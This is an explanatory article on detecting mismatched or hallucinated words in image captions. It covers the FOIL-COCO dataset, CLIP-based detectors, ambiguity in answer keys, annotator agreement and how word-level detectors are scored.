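# Detecting wrong words in image captions

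## What does it mean to detect the wrong words in a caption?

An image caption describes a picture. Wrong-word detection is the task of finding the particular words in a caption that do not match the picture, though the rest of the caption may be correct. Computer programs now write captions hundreds of words long, and a single wrong count or colour can undermine a reader's trust in the whole text, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *DetailVerifyBench* (2026).

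Much of this field's vocabulary comes from *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2017). In their conference slides, Shekhar and colleagues give a correct caption for one of the study's photographs: "People riding bicycles down the road approaching a pigeon." If you change the last word to "dog", the other eight words still fit.

The captioner is the person or model that wrote the caption. The detector is the program that should mark "dog" and leave the other eight words unmarked. "Dog" is a mismatched word, meaning any word that does not fit the image. In the cyclists example it is also a foil, a wrong word that somebody put into a correct caption on purpose. If a captioning model had produced "dog" on its own, it would be a hallucinated word, meaning a word in a generated caption that the image does not support. The wider term,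 "mismatched word", is useful because the error can be in the image. If someone asks an image generator for cyclists approaching a dog and it draws a bird, nothing is wrong with the text, which came first, but a detector that compares the two should still mark "dog".

### Levels of judgement

The coarsest way to detect errors is to judge only whether the caption as a whole contains one. This helps somewhat with a nine-word caption but can be nearly useless with a long one. Wang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a Google vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together), describe 1,000 images of five kinds, and paid annotators to correct the results. Of the captions for natural scenes, 26% contained at least one error, as did 90% of those for film posters. Labeling every poster caption faulty would therefore be right 90% of the time, but the reader would still have to check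 some 257 words to find about three errors.

Judging each sentence separately narrows the search for wrong words. Wang and colleagues follow the usual convention of labelling a whole sentence hallucinated if it contains even one hallucinated token. Park, Kim and Kim (2025) object in *HalLoc* that labels on long segments group correct words with wrong ones. Some systems instead break the caption into atomic facts, which are small claims such as "there are bicycles", and check each one. The user then learns which claim fails, but may still have to work out which words in the caption expressed it.

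Spans, words and tokens are units smaller than the sentence. A span is a run of neighbouring words, such as "a dog". A token is the unit of text that a model processes, and it is often only part of a word. A warning about just the second half of "snowboard" would not help a reader, so detectors that work on tokens commonly convert their scores to larger units. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024), for instance, averages the scores of a word's tokens to get one score for the word. Token scores can also show degrees of doubt before the caption is finished. Park and colleagues built a detector that gives each token a probability of error while the captioner is still generating text, so that an interface can point the reader to a doubtful passage without dismissing it.

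If we know which words in a caption are wrong, we also know which sentences are faulty. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) goes from parts to whole in this way. It scores every object that a caption mentions and uses the worst of those scores as the caption's score, so that several correct objects do not make up for a hallucinated one. A single caption score, however, does not identify which words are wrong.

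### Deciding, locating, correcting

Finding fault with a caption involves three tasks that are easy to confuse: deciding, locating and correcting. *CAPTION* (Ferreira, Meneghetti and Santos, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a woman cutting a cake with the caption "a woman cutting a pizza". Here, deciding means concluding that the caption contains an error, locating means marking "pizza", and correcting means replacing it with "cake".

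Correcting a wrong word takes more knowledge than locating it. To mark "pizza" as wrong, a program only has to establish that the image contains no pizza, but to correct the caption it must also recognise the cake. Still, a program need not finish locating the error before it looks for a correction. The system of Ferreira and colleagues lists the nouns in the caption and the objects that an object detector finds in the image. If a noun has no matching object, the system treats it as a possible error and looks for an unmentioned object of the same broad category. It calls the caption wrong only if it finds one. It therefore determines at the same time whether the caption is wrong, which word is wrong and what should replace it, and it gives a reason.

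Detection and correction also fail together. If the object detector misses the cake in a picture whose caption says "pizza", the system has no substitute for the word and accepts the caption as correct. Ferreira and colleagues describe another failure, using a picture of a man on a motorcycle with a woman behind him walking with a bicycle. The caption "a man riding a bicycle" is wrong, but a check on objects alone would miss the error because the picture does contain a bicycle.

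### One error, or any number

How hard it is to locate a wrong word depends a great deal on what the detector may assume. In the one-error setting, every test caption contains exactly one wrong word, so the detector only has to score all the words and return the one with the worst score. The detector uses only the order of the scores, so it does not matter how bad the worst one is.

In the open setting, any number of words may be wrong, including none. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) formally defines this task for video captions. The system gives each token x_i in the caption a label y_i, which is 1 if the token is hallucinated and 0 if it is not, and neighbouring 1s form a span. For the nine-word cyclists caption, the one-error setting allows nine possible answers, while the open setting allows 2^9, or 512, including the answer that no word is wrong.

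A detector that always picks the word with the worst error score will raise a false alarm on every correct caption, because some word always scores worst. If three words are wrong, it will miss two. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) make this point in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, and instead flag every word whose error score is above a threshold. A harder problem is that a threshold works only if scores are comparable across captions, while picking the worst word only requires comparing scores within one caption. Gomes and colleagues note that differences in length alone can make scores less comparable. A threshold set on long captions tends to be too strict for short ones, so the detector flags too few words in them.

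Errors are also rare. In the captioning part of HalLoc, Park and colleagues planted between zero and six errors per caption. The captions average 57.5 words, of which 2.7, or about 5%, are wrong. A detector that caught every wrong word and mistakenly flagged only one correct word in twenty would flag two or three of the roughly 55 correct words in an average caption. That is about as many as there are real errors, so about half of its flags would be false. In the one-error setting, the same detector might look nearly perfect, because a correct word counts against it only if it scores higher than the wrong one.

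### The FOIL study

The three tasks and the one-error setting both go back to Shekhar and colleagues, who were concerned about models that answer questions about pictures. By 2017 these models were scoring well, but there were signs that they made little use of the pictures. Almost half the questions in one popular set could be answered without the picture. An earlier attempt at a stricter test had paired true captions with false ones, but the false ones differed in several places at once. For example, two elephants in a grass field became a herd of giraffes in a dirt field. Captions with more changes are easier to reject, so Shekhar and colleagues wanted captions with one error in a known place.

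They started from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs, each with object labels and at least five captions written by people. The labels come from 91 categories (dog, bicycle) that fall into 11 broader groups (animal, vehicle). They left out names of more than one word, such as "traffic light", which left 73 categories. They then paired words within each group, such as bicycle with motorcycle and bird with dog. This gave 472 pairs. They put 256 in the training set and the other 216 in the test set, so that a model could not succeed by memorising swaps.

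A noun could be replaced only if it occurred in more than one caption of the same image, as a sign that it named something prominent. The foil could not name any object labeled in the image, since the new caption might then be true. Even with these restrictions, the procedure produced more than three million false captions, far more than the study needed.

To choose among them, Shekhar and colleagues used Neuraltalk, a captioning model trained on the original MS-COCO captions. For each candidate they computed the model's loss, which measures how far the candidate was from what the model would have written for that image, and used one minus the loss as a stand-in for the caption's probability. They kept the candidate with the highest value, so the hardest foil by this definition is the false caption that a captioning model of the time was most likely to write.

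The finished dataset, FOIL-COCO, has 297,268 entries on 97,847 images. Each entry consists of an image, its original caption and one foil caption. Shekhar and colleagues used it to set models three tasks. The first was to classify a caption as correct or foil. The second was to find the foil word in a foil caption. The third was to choose the right replacement when also given the foil word. They tested two models built for answering questions about images (LSTM + norm I and HieCoAtt) and one captioning model (IC-Wang).

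| Accuracy, % | Classifying, all captions | Classifying, foil captions only | Finding the foil among nouns | Finding it among all content words | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | – | 23.3 | 15.9 | 1.4 |
| IC-Wang | 42.2 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| LSTM + norm I | 63.3 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 4.7 |
| HieCoAtt | 64.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 4.2 |

The best classifier, HieCoAtt, scored 64.1% because it tended to accept captions. It accepted 92% of the correct ones but caught little more than a third of the foils. To make the question-answering models locate an error, Shekhar and colleagues hid one word at a time and measured how much the model's prediction changed. When choosing only among the nouns, HieCoAtt found the foil in 38.8% of captions, compared with 23.3% for random guessing. IC-Wang was weak at finding the foil but several times better than the other models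 at replacing it with the correct word. Shekhar and colleagues attribute this to IC-Wang being a generative model, which is built to produce words.

Accuracy varied widely between word pairs, which the averages don't show. When "giraffe" replaced "zebra", HieCoAtt located the error in 2% of captions and LSTM + norm I located it in 89%. When "elephant" replaced "zebra", HieCoAtt located the error in 95%. In the classification task, both question-answering models made more errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the original, and when either word was common in the dataset.

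For comparison, 738 native English speakers judged 984 image-caption pairs, three people to a pair. They decided whether the caption was wrong and, if they thought so, marked the error. By majority vote, they classified 92.9% of captions correctly and marked the right word in 97.0% of cases, or 73.6% when all three had to agree. The 97.0% and 73.6% figures count only foil captions that the raters had already recognised as wrong, whereas the models had to find the foil in every foil caption. The majority recognised 94.5% of the foil captions, so people completed both steps on roughly 92% of them, far more than any model in the study.

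The fall from 97.0% to 73.6% is mostly not evidence of deep disagreement, because scattered, independent mistakes would produce both numbers. If three raters each mark the right word 90% of the time and err independently, all three will be right in 73% of cases and a majority will be right in 97%. When deciding whether a caption was wrong at all, however, the raters tended to make mistakes on the same captions. All three were right on 76.3% of captions, so if their mistakes had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98%. The majority was right on 92.9%.

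Shekhar and colleagues looked at the captions on which all three raters gave the wrong answer. When the raters had rejected an original caption, it nearly always did contain a mistake, such as "motorcycle" for a bicycle. All three raters also accepted some foils. One read "Blue and banana large birds on tree with metal pot". The original word was "orange", used as a colour, but MS-COCO lists it as a food, so the procedure replaced it with another fruit. The raters presumably read "banana" as a colour too. Another foil had "keyboard" in place of "laptop" in the caption for a picture of a cat lying on a bed beside an open laptop. The answer key lists "keyboard" as an error, but accepting it was understandable because a laptop has a keyboard.

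FOIL also tests a narrow range of errors. As the survey *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (2019) notes, it swaps only nouns, from fewer than 100 categories, so a good score doesn't show that a detector can catch a wrong colour or a wrong relation between objects. A model given only the text did poorly in the original study (55.6% on classification), but *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions* (2018) later reported a strong linguistic bias in the data. *BEiTScore* (2026) still uses noun swaps of this kind, on photographs with a wider range of objects, to test judgements of whole captions.

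On the original dataset, the phrase critic from *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks et al., 2018) raised accuracy at finding the foil word to 73.7%. Nam and colleagues raised it to 83.6% in 2024 with a method that scores words using a model called CLIP and needs no training on labelled errors.

### CLIP and its similarity score

CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) consists of two networks trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in a common version), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training raised the similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher when they point in closer directions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021)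 uses this cosine to grade captions. The grade is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the caption's vector and v is the image's. In practice the cosines ran from about zero to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a scale from 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on FOIL by scoring the true caption and the foil caption for the same image. The true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. This task is easier than any of the three that Shekhar and colleagues set, because someone who already has the correct caption can find the wrong word by comparing the two texts. The score is much less informative for a single caption. Nam and colleagues show a picture with the caption "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", in which "snowboard" is wrong. Its CLIPScore is 61.3 out of 100. The model was trained to match whole texts with whole images, so it produces one number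 for the entire caption, and that number doesn't show whether the error is "snowboard" or "slope". To locate the error, a method has to measure how the score changes when a word is removed, or examine the computation inside the model that produced the score.

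## Why is it often unclear which word is wrong?

A picture of a man riding a bicycle past a horse is captioned "A man rides a horse". The caption is false, but it is unclear which word is wrong. Changing "horse" to "bicycle" would make it true, and so would changing "rides" to "passes". Nothing in the picture favours either correction, because the man is riding something and there is a horse.

Suppose a detector flags only "rides". Its score depends on the answer key, the set of words that the people who built the test consider wrong. If the key marks only "rides", the detector is fully right. If the key marks only "horse", the detector has one false alarm and one missed error. If the key marks all of "rides a horse", the flag is correct, but the detector has found only one of the three wrong words.

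A third repair is to insert "past", since "A man rides past a horse" is true and keeps all the original words. Under that repair, the original caption contains an error but no wrong word.

In FOIL-COCO, the wrong word is known because the answer key records which word Shekhar and colleagues swapped in. A caption written by a model has no such record, so someone has to decide which word is wrong. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is a test set built largely from captions by ten vision-language models. It lists "a man riding a horse", used for a man standing next to a horse, as an example of a wrong relation between objects. That label is the natural choice if the picture shows nothing else he could be riding. If he were on a bicycle next to the horse, "wrong object" would describe the error equally well.

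Swapped attributes raise the same difficulty with two words at a time. Suppose the picture shows a blue cube on a red ball, and the caption reads "a red cube on a blue ball". Every word names something visible, and no one-word replacement makes the caption true. Swapping the adjectives gives "a blue cube on a red ball", which is correct. Swapping the nouns gives "a red ball on a blue cube", which fixes the colours but puts the wrong object on top, so "on" must also become "under". The first repair changes two words and the second changes three, so counting changes favours blaming the adjectives. If the caption had said "next to" instead of "on", both repairs would change two words, and a detector that flagged the nouns would miss every word in an answer key that listed the adjectives.

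### Other sources of doubt

People who agree on what a caption gets wrong may still disagree about where the wrong words begin and end. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, discuss a caption that mentions books where the picture shows containers and boxes. They want a detector to mark "books", and note that earlier methods might mark "revealing several books", although "revealing several" is arguably true of the containers. Boundaries often matter because many errors are longer than one word. In the captions people labeled for the study, the marked spans averaged 1.47 words for wrong objects and 2.99 for wrong names of people and places.

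A wrong noun can also make other words wrong. If a model mentions apples that are not in the picture, it may then describe where they lie. You could count this as one error or several. When Wada and colleagues generate artificial errors for training, they tag every later mention of the wrong object and link it to the first.

It is hard to say whether a vague or figurative word is wrong. In one example from Saito and colleagues, the caption describes a pizza with one slice "partially removed", and the annotation marks "partially" as wrong. Someone less strict might accept it. Another example, a prompt for an image generator, mentions "flickers of a sparkling stream", and the annotation marks the whole phrase. If the problem is that no stream is visible, marking "stream" would be enough. The same prompt calls a moose "majestic", and it is hard to see how a picture of a moose could show that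 word to be wrong.

People also disagree about whether near-synonyms are wrong. Calling a pizza "food" is imprecise but true. Some readers will think it a mistake to call a young woman a "girl" or a small sofa a "chair", while others will consider it ordinary usage.

Sometimes the picture doesn't show whether a word is wrong because the object is too small to recognise. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a caption for a Mac screenshot wrongly lists a Safari icon in the dock. Readers can check this only because the printed figure enlarges the tiny areas.

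Other claims concern things that no picture shows, such as a smell, or a boy "wondering" about something. Researchers handle these in incompatible ways. Saito and colleagues label a sentence "unknown" if its truth depends on smell or wind, and leave it out of the test. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* counts the phrase "in the school" as a hallucination when the video doesn't reveal the setting. It classes such phrases as "invented", and uses "contradictory" for errors such as calling a girl "a man". *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes an entry to a competition on marking hallucinated spans, prompts a model to mark anything the image does not clearly support, but to give doubtful spans a low grade. If a detector left "in the school" unmarked, the omission would be ignored under the first policy, penalised heavily under the second and penalised lightly under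 the third.

### The smallest edit

One natural definition is that the wrong words are only those you must change to make the text true. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a study of language-model responses, applied this definition by instructing annotators to mark the smallest spans that would need to change to make an unsupported response supported.

This definition rules out marking all of "revealing several books" as wrong if changing "books" is enough. It also rules out treating "rides a horse" as a three-word error. If "To the left" should be "To the right", only "left" is wrong. In the example of the cube on the ball, the adjectives are wrong. But the definition doesn't determine whether "horse" or "rides" is wrong, since changing either is a one-word edit. It also leaves "small" undefined. By word count, changing "cat" to "kitten" is as large an edit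 as changing "cat" to "ship".

*HalCECE* (Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of an edit by meaning instead. Its program starts with a list of the objects named in the caption and a list of the objects people have annotated in the image. It looks up both in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy from general to specific, and can replace, delete or insert objects to turn the first list into the second. The size of a replacement is the length of the shortest path between the two meanings. The size of a deletion is the length of the path up to the most general entry, "entity", so the program usually replaces "daybed" with "couch" rather than deleting it. A matching algorithm pairs the objects so that the total size of the edits is as small as possible. The program also suggests insertions, but Lymperaiou and colleagues leave them out of the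 total because a short caption can omit things without being wrong.

The hierarchy allows broader terms, so calling a pizza "food" is not an error. Calling a woman a "girl" is an error because "girl" is more specific than the annotation supports. Calling a sofa a "chair" is also an error because neither term includes the other. But the program compares the caption with the annotations, not with the picture. If the annotators wrote "dog" and the caption has "dalmatian", the program counts a hallucination even when the dog is a dalmatian.

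Relations between objects again make it unclear which word is wrong. In one of Lymperaiou and colleagues' examples, a caption puts a dog on a man's lap, but the picture shows a laptop on his lap and the dog next to him. When the program edits relations alone, it only inserts "next to", which marks no word in the caption as wrong. When it edits triples of object, relation and object, it replaces dog–on–lap with laptop–on–lap and inserts dog–next to–man. This marks "dog" as wrong, although there is a dog in the picture.

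In another example, the caption has a person "jumping" a horse, and the program replaces "jumping" with "riding". It could have kept the verb and changed the object, because the picture also contains an obstacle that the person could be said to be jumping. So the correction changes the object in the dog example but the relation in this one. The wrong word in "A man rides a horse" would be "horse" if we followed the dog example and "rides" if we followed the jumping example.

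Costs do not offer a principled way to decide which word is wrong. Lymperaiou and colleagues note that the hierarchy of relations is much shallower than that of objects, so a step between two verbs and a step between two nouns are not on the same scale. They also count what they call "collateral damage". If a caption says people are eating food and there is no food, the program deletes the relation "eating" along with the object. This helps explain why their counts for relations are so high. In their 2025 tests on photographs that already had human annotations, 25% of the objects and 51% of the relations named by the captioner GiT-large counted as hallucinated. For one version of BLIP-base, 95% of the relations did. It is hard to believe that nearly every relation in those captions was false in the ordinary sense. Many pairs of objects that a caption connects have no direct link in the annotations.

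Wada and colleagues also require that replacing the marked words be enough to correct the caption. This rules out marking just one of two swapped colours. Marking either "horse" or "rides" would still meet the requirement, and they acknowledge that the correct text often has several valid forms, which makes it hard to define a single answer key for the spans.

### Two ways of making an answer key

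One way to make an answer key is to have people correct the caption, then compare it with the original. Wang and colleagues did this with Gemini-3-Pro's captions, and required annotators to keep the original sentence structure and vocabulary. A program compared the two versions and marked the words that differed as wrong. The annotators didn't have to decide where a span begins, and every label comes with a correction.

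But the key then records one person's correction. In the horse caption, the wrong word is "horse" if the annotator changes it to "bicycle", but "rides" if they change that to "passes". If they insert "past" instead, no word in the original is marked as wrong. Comparing texts can also pick up changes that are only grammatical. If "Two dogs are asleep" is corrected to "One dog is asleep", then "Two", "dogs" and "are" all differ, though only the number was wrong. Practice on this can vary even within one project. The supplement to *ZINA* includes the prompts that Wada and colleagues used to plant errors. Under the prompt for inserting a wrong number, a noun changed to match the number needs no tag, but it does need one under the prompt for checking the result.

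Payment may matter too. Wang and colleagues paid annotators 17 yuan for a caption found to contain errors and 12 yuan for one without, to encourage thorough checking. The higher rate probably had that effect, but it also gave annotators a reason to correct a doubtful word rather than leave it.

The other way is to judge each sentence first and then locate the errors. Saito and colleagues had annotators label each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, following a scheme from an earlier dataset called M-HalDetect. This produced about 104,000 sentences with a definite label, 16,800 of them incorrect. Annotators then marked the faulty segments and assigned each a type, such as object, attribute or relation. Because they did not have to write a correction, they did not have to find the smallest span.

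Saito and colleagues made sentences their main unit partly because they think span labels are more subjective. Their own error types show why, since "riding" a horse is listed as a relation even though attributes are said to include actions. In one example, "holding" a glass of wine is labeled as an attribute.

*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* combines the two approaches. Annotators first marked each wrong span and then changed it as little as possible, by substitution or deletion. Because they could not insert words, they had to assign every error to a word already in the caption, but they still had to choose which word.

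### How far do annotators agree?

If these doubts were rare, two people labelling the same captions would mark nearly the same words. There is little evidence on whether they do for still images. Wada and colleagues collected labels from 211 crowd workers and excluded responses that looked suspicious, but they report no measure of agreement. The papers by Wang and colleagues and by Saito and colleagues don't report one either.

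The most useful figures on annotator agreement come from video captions. For *Models See Hallucinations* (2023), three graduate students with detailed instructions labelled the same captions at three levels. The paper reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Paragraph | Sentence | Word |
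|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet videos | 0.741 | 0.647 | 0.564 |
| YouCook2 videos | 0.783 | 0.766 | 0.688 |

Agreement falls at each step from paragraph to word on both sets of videos. The paper attributes the low agreement at the word level to greater uncertainty and ambiguity.

An alpha of 0.564 is easier to judge when converted into shares of words. If each annotator marks 5% of the words, two annotators would give the same label to about 96% of all words, but nearly all of those are words that neither marked. A word that one annotator marked would have only about a 59% chance of being marked by the other, or about 65% if each marked 20% of the words. So if you treated one annotator as a detector and another as the answer key, the detector would score roughly 60% on both precision and recall. The study's key, based on the majority of three people, should be steadier than any one of them.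 Still, a detector that falls well short of 100% against such a key may be misreading the videos less often than its score suggests.

Annotators sometimes disagree about which span is wrong because they disagree about whether there is an error at all. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers the outputs of vision-language models in several languages, measures agreement separately on whether an output contains a hallucination, what type it is and which span is wrong. Agreement improves when the comparison accounts for whether annotators already agree on the other questions.

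The study that used the smallest-edit definition also found limited agreement. After a pilot with 17 annotators and a revision of the guidelines, three annotators labelled each response. Their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucinated span was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.39 and 0.55 (0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures don't include disagreement over which words to mark. The raters in the FOIL study were much better at identifying the wrong word, but they only had to find single swapped nouns.

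### What careful procedure can fix

Annotation instructions can settle many of these disagreements in advance. *ZINA* tells annotators to select "on" if a caption says "an apple on the table" and the apple is not on the table. If the caption says "a red apple" and the picture shows a book instead, they should select only "apple". Rules like these should make annotators more consistent, and a detector can follow them too. But the rules are conventions, and a detector can break them without misreading the picture. If the apple is on a chair, "table" is as good a candidate as "on", but a detector that flags "table" would score lower.

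An "unknown" label helps with objects too small to see and claims about smell. *FaithBench* (2024), a study of text summaries, provides evidence on the effect of such a label. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for the two clearest classes, consistent summaries and unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.58 when the analysis included "questionable" as a third class, with unwanted hallucinations and everything acceptable as the other two. People agree fairly well about clear cases and much less about which cases are unclear. Removing the doubtful cases makes the rest of the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than real captions would be. An "unknown" label does not help with the horse caption, because everybody can see that the sentence is false.

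Reviewing annotators' work catches careless mistakes. Saito and colleagues ran a pilot with five annotators on 100 images, kept the annotators who met their standard, and checked the work in batches of about 200 images. They gave trusted annotators' votes more weight. The researchers themselves reviewed any sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators called incorrect, and they decided the ambiguous cases.

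Both of the 2026 benchmarks report a figure of 97% from a quality check, but in *HalDec-Bench* this figure doesn't measure how accurately errors were located. The researchers checked whether each of 539 sampled sentences was true of its image, and judged 97% of the labels correct. An annotator could have marked the wrong segment in every false sentence without lowering the result. The check was also not independent, since the same team had settled the hard cases. And because about 84% of the labelled sentences in the dataset are correct, calling every sentence correct would score around 84% on a typical sample.

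Wang and colleagues set 97% as the threshold for accepting a batch of annotations and sent batches below it back for revision. The paper does not specify what the percentage counts. If it counts words, the standard is loose, because 3% of an average film-poster caption is nearly eight words, and only about three places in the caption contain errors. Whatever the unit, a reviewer who sees "horse" marked in the horse caption will probably accept it, and the same reviewer would have accepted "rides". This kind of review can show that a label is defensible but cannot rule out other defensible labels.

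Another response is to use grades instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* uses a prompt in which each marked span gets one of three grades for how likely a panel of three human annotators would be to agree that it is hallucinated. Grades suit vague words and barely visible objects, where people are unsure, but they work badly when changing either of two words would fix the caption. If two annotators mark "horse" and the third marks "rides", neither word gets full agreement, although all three are certain that the caption is wrong.

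## How are word-level detectors scored?

Researchers score a detector by comparing its flags with the answer key. A flagged word is a true positive (TP) if it is wrong and a false positive (FP), or false alarm, if it is correct. An unflagged word is a false negative (FN), or missed error, if it is wrong and a true negative (TN) if it is correct. Most measures in this field combine the counts of these four outcomes.

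Suppose a test has 100 captions of ten words each. Forty captions each contain one wrong word and the other 60 are correct, so 40 of the 1,000 words are wrong, a base rate of 4%. Detector A flags 60 words, and 30 of them are wrong. Detector B flags 15 words, and 12 of them are wrong. A therefore has 30 true positives (TP), 30 false positives (FP), 10 false negatives (FN) and 930 true negatives (TN). B has 12 TP, 3 FP, 28 FN and 957 TN.

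| Measure | Formula | Detector A | Detector B | Flagging every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (P) | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 80% | 4% |
| Recall (R) | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R) | 60% | 43.6% | 7.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 3.1% | 0.3% | 100% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 50% | 20% | 96% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than their plain average is. B's precision and recall average 55%, but its F1 is only 43.6% because it misses most errors. In terms of counts, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so true negatives do not affect it.

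Accuracy, the share of words that a detector labels correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that never flagged anything would score 96.0%. Detector A also scores 96.0%, and detector B scores 96.9%.

### False alarms and the base rate

The false positive rate is the share of correct words that a detector flags, while the false discovery rate is the share of its flags that are false alarms. Detector A's 30 false alarms give it a false positive rate of 3.1% (30 of 960 correct words) and a false discovery rate of 50% (30 of 60 flags). Someone who saw only the false positive rate might expect A's flags to be reliable.

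The base rate connects the two figures. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

For A, both terms in the denominator equal 3%, so its precision is 50%. If 40% of the words were wrong and A had the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 94%. Precision measured on a test with many errors therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary captions. In 2025, Gomes and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 7.1% and a precision of 21.0% for the strictest setting of a CLIP-based detector. Their way of averaging probably lowers the precision figure, for a reason given below.

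The base rate also determines what a detector can score with no skill at all. If it flags every word, its precision is b and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × b × 1 / (b + 1) = 2b / (1 + b).

If a share b of the words are wrong, a program that flags every word has an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), which is 7.7% when b is 4%, 33% when b is 20% and 67% when b is 50%. Flagging words at random does worse. A program that flags a random share q of the words will have a precision of about b and a recall of about q, so its F1 will be about 2bq / (b + q), which rises until q reaches 1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves more generally that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. A detector that scores below 2b / (1 + b) would improve its F1 by flagging every word.

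The formula also applies to judgements of whole captions. At the error rates that Wang and colleagues found, calling every caption faulty would score an F1 of 41% on natural scenes (b = 26%) and 95% on film posters (b = 90%). Some test organisers publish such baselines. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry to a competition on finding hallucinated spans in text, lists official "mark-all" and "mark-none" baselines.

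### Location accuracy

Petryk and colleagues use a different measure, location accuracy, to test whether a detector points to the right place. It is the share of captions known to contain a hallucinated object in which the detector correctly identifies at least one such object. In their paper, "correctly identifies" has two meanings, depending on the detector.

ALOHa, the 2024 study's own method, succeeds on a caption if the object with the worst score is truly hallucinated. We call this top-word location accuracy. CHAIR, an older method that checks captions against a fixed list of objects, makes yes-or-no decisions and may flag several objects. It succeeds if any of them is hallucinated, which we call any-flag location accuracy. On HAT, a set of captions that experts labelled by hand for the study, ALOHa scored 20.3% and CHAIR 6.7%, but the two figures measure slightly different things.

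In the 100-caption example, A's any-flag location accuracy is 75% and B's is 30%. These match their recall because each faulty caption has only one wrong word. If a caption had three wrong words, flagging one of them would count as a full success, although recall on that caption would be 33%. A program that flags every word scores 100% on the any-flag form, since its flags always include the wrong word. The top-word form is harder to exploit, because a program that chose one of the ten words at random would be right only 10% of the time.

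False alarms on correct captions don't affect either form, because both are calculated only from faulty captions. A detector could find 30 of the 40 wrong words, make no false alarms in the faulty captions and flag all 600 words of the correct ones. Its any-flag location accuracy would be 75%, the same as A's, but its precision would be 4.8%. In the FOIL test, Nam and colleagues had their detector name one word in every caption, whether or not the caption contained an error. It picked the full stop in one correct caption and the word "medium" in another, and neither mistake lowered its location accuracy.

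### Ranking whole captions

For this reason, Petryk and colleagues pair location accuracy with average precision for whole captions, which tests whether a detector can tell faulty captions from correct ones. The detector gives each caption a score, and the researchers rank the captions from most to least suspect. They then move the threshold down the list. Each time recall rises, they record the precision at that point, and they average these values, weighting each by the rise in recall:

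average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ.

Suppose a detector ranks five captions in the order correct, faulty, faulty, correct, correct. Recall rises at the second caption, where precision is 1/2, and at the third, where it is 2/3. Each of these captions adds half of the recall, so average precision is the mean of 1/2 and 2/3, or about 58%.

Uninformative scores would give an average precision about equal to the share of faulty captions. Petryk and colleagues' majority-vote baseline scores 50% on FOIL, where half the captions are foils, and 33.75% on HAT, which would correspond to 135 faulty captions out of 400. Location accuracy on HAT is therefore measured on few captions, and a difference of 0.75 percentage points is about one caption.

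Location accuracy and average precision can rank detectors in opposite orders. In 2024, the larger version of Nam and colleagues' detector had a location accuracy of 34.8% on HAT, compared with 20.3% for ALOHa. Its average precision was lower, at 36.0% compared with 48.6% for ALOHa, which also had access to correct captions written by people. Nam and colleagues' detector was therefore better than ALOHa at locating the error in a caption known to be wrong, but hardly better than the baseline at telling which captions were wrong. Gomes and colleagues found a similar conflict within one detector. On FOIL, as they relaxed the limit on the false discovery rate from 10% to 50%, top-word location accuracy rose from 33.7% to 48.8% and any-flag location accuracy from 34.4% to 54.9%. Average precision fell from 60.8% to 54.7% because the detector flagged more of the correct captions.

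A detector can score 100% on both any-flag location accuracy and average precision without showing readers which words are wrong. If every faulty caption had ten words, one of them wrong, a detector could get both scores by flagging all ten words in those captions and none in correct captions. Its precision on words would be only 10%.

Another measure for rankings is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The five-caption ranking has six possible pairs of a faulty caption and a correct one. The faulty caption ranks higher in four of them, so AUROC is 67%. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of 50%.

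Unlike average precision, AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can look good when errors are rare. Both measures can also be used to evaluate rankings of single words. If we score the words A flags as 1 and the rest as 0, A's AUROC over the 1,000 words is 86%. Its average precision is only 38.5%, because A's flags catch 75% of the errors at a precision of 50%, and catching the rest requires flagging every word, at a precision of 4%.

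### Overlap between spans

Counting whole hits and misses works badly when a detector marks spans, because a span may cover the right word and some others. The usual overlap measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the detector and the answer key mark, divided by the number that either marks. Suppose a detector marks "revealing several books" in the caption where only "books" is wrong. The detector's span has 23 characters, counting spaces, and "books" has five, so IoU is 5/23, or 22%.

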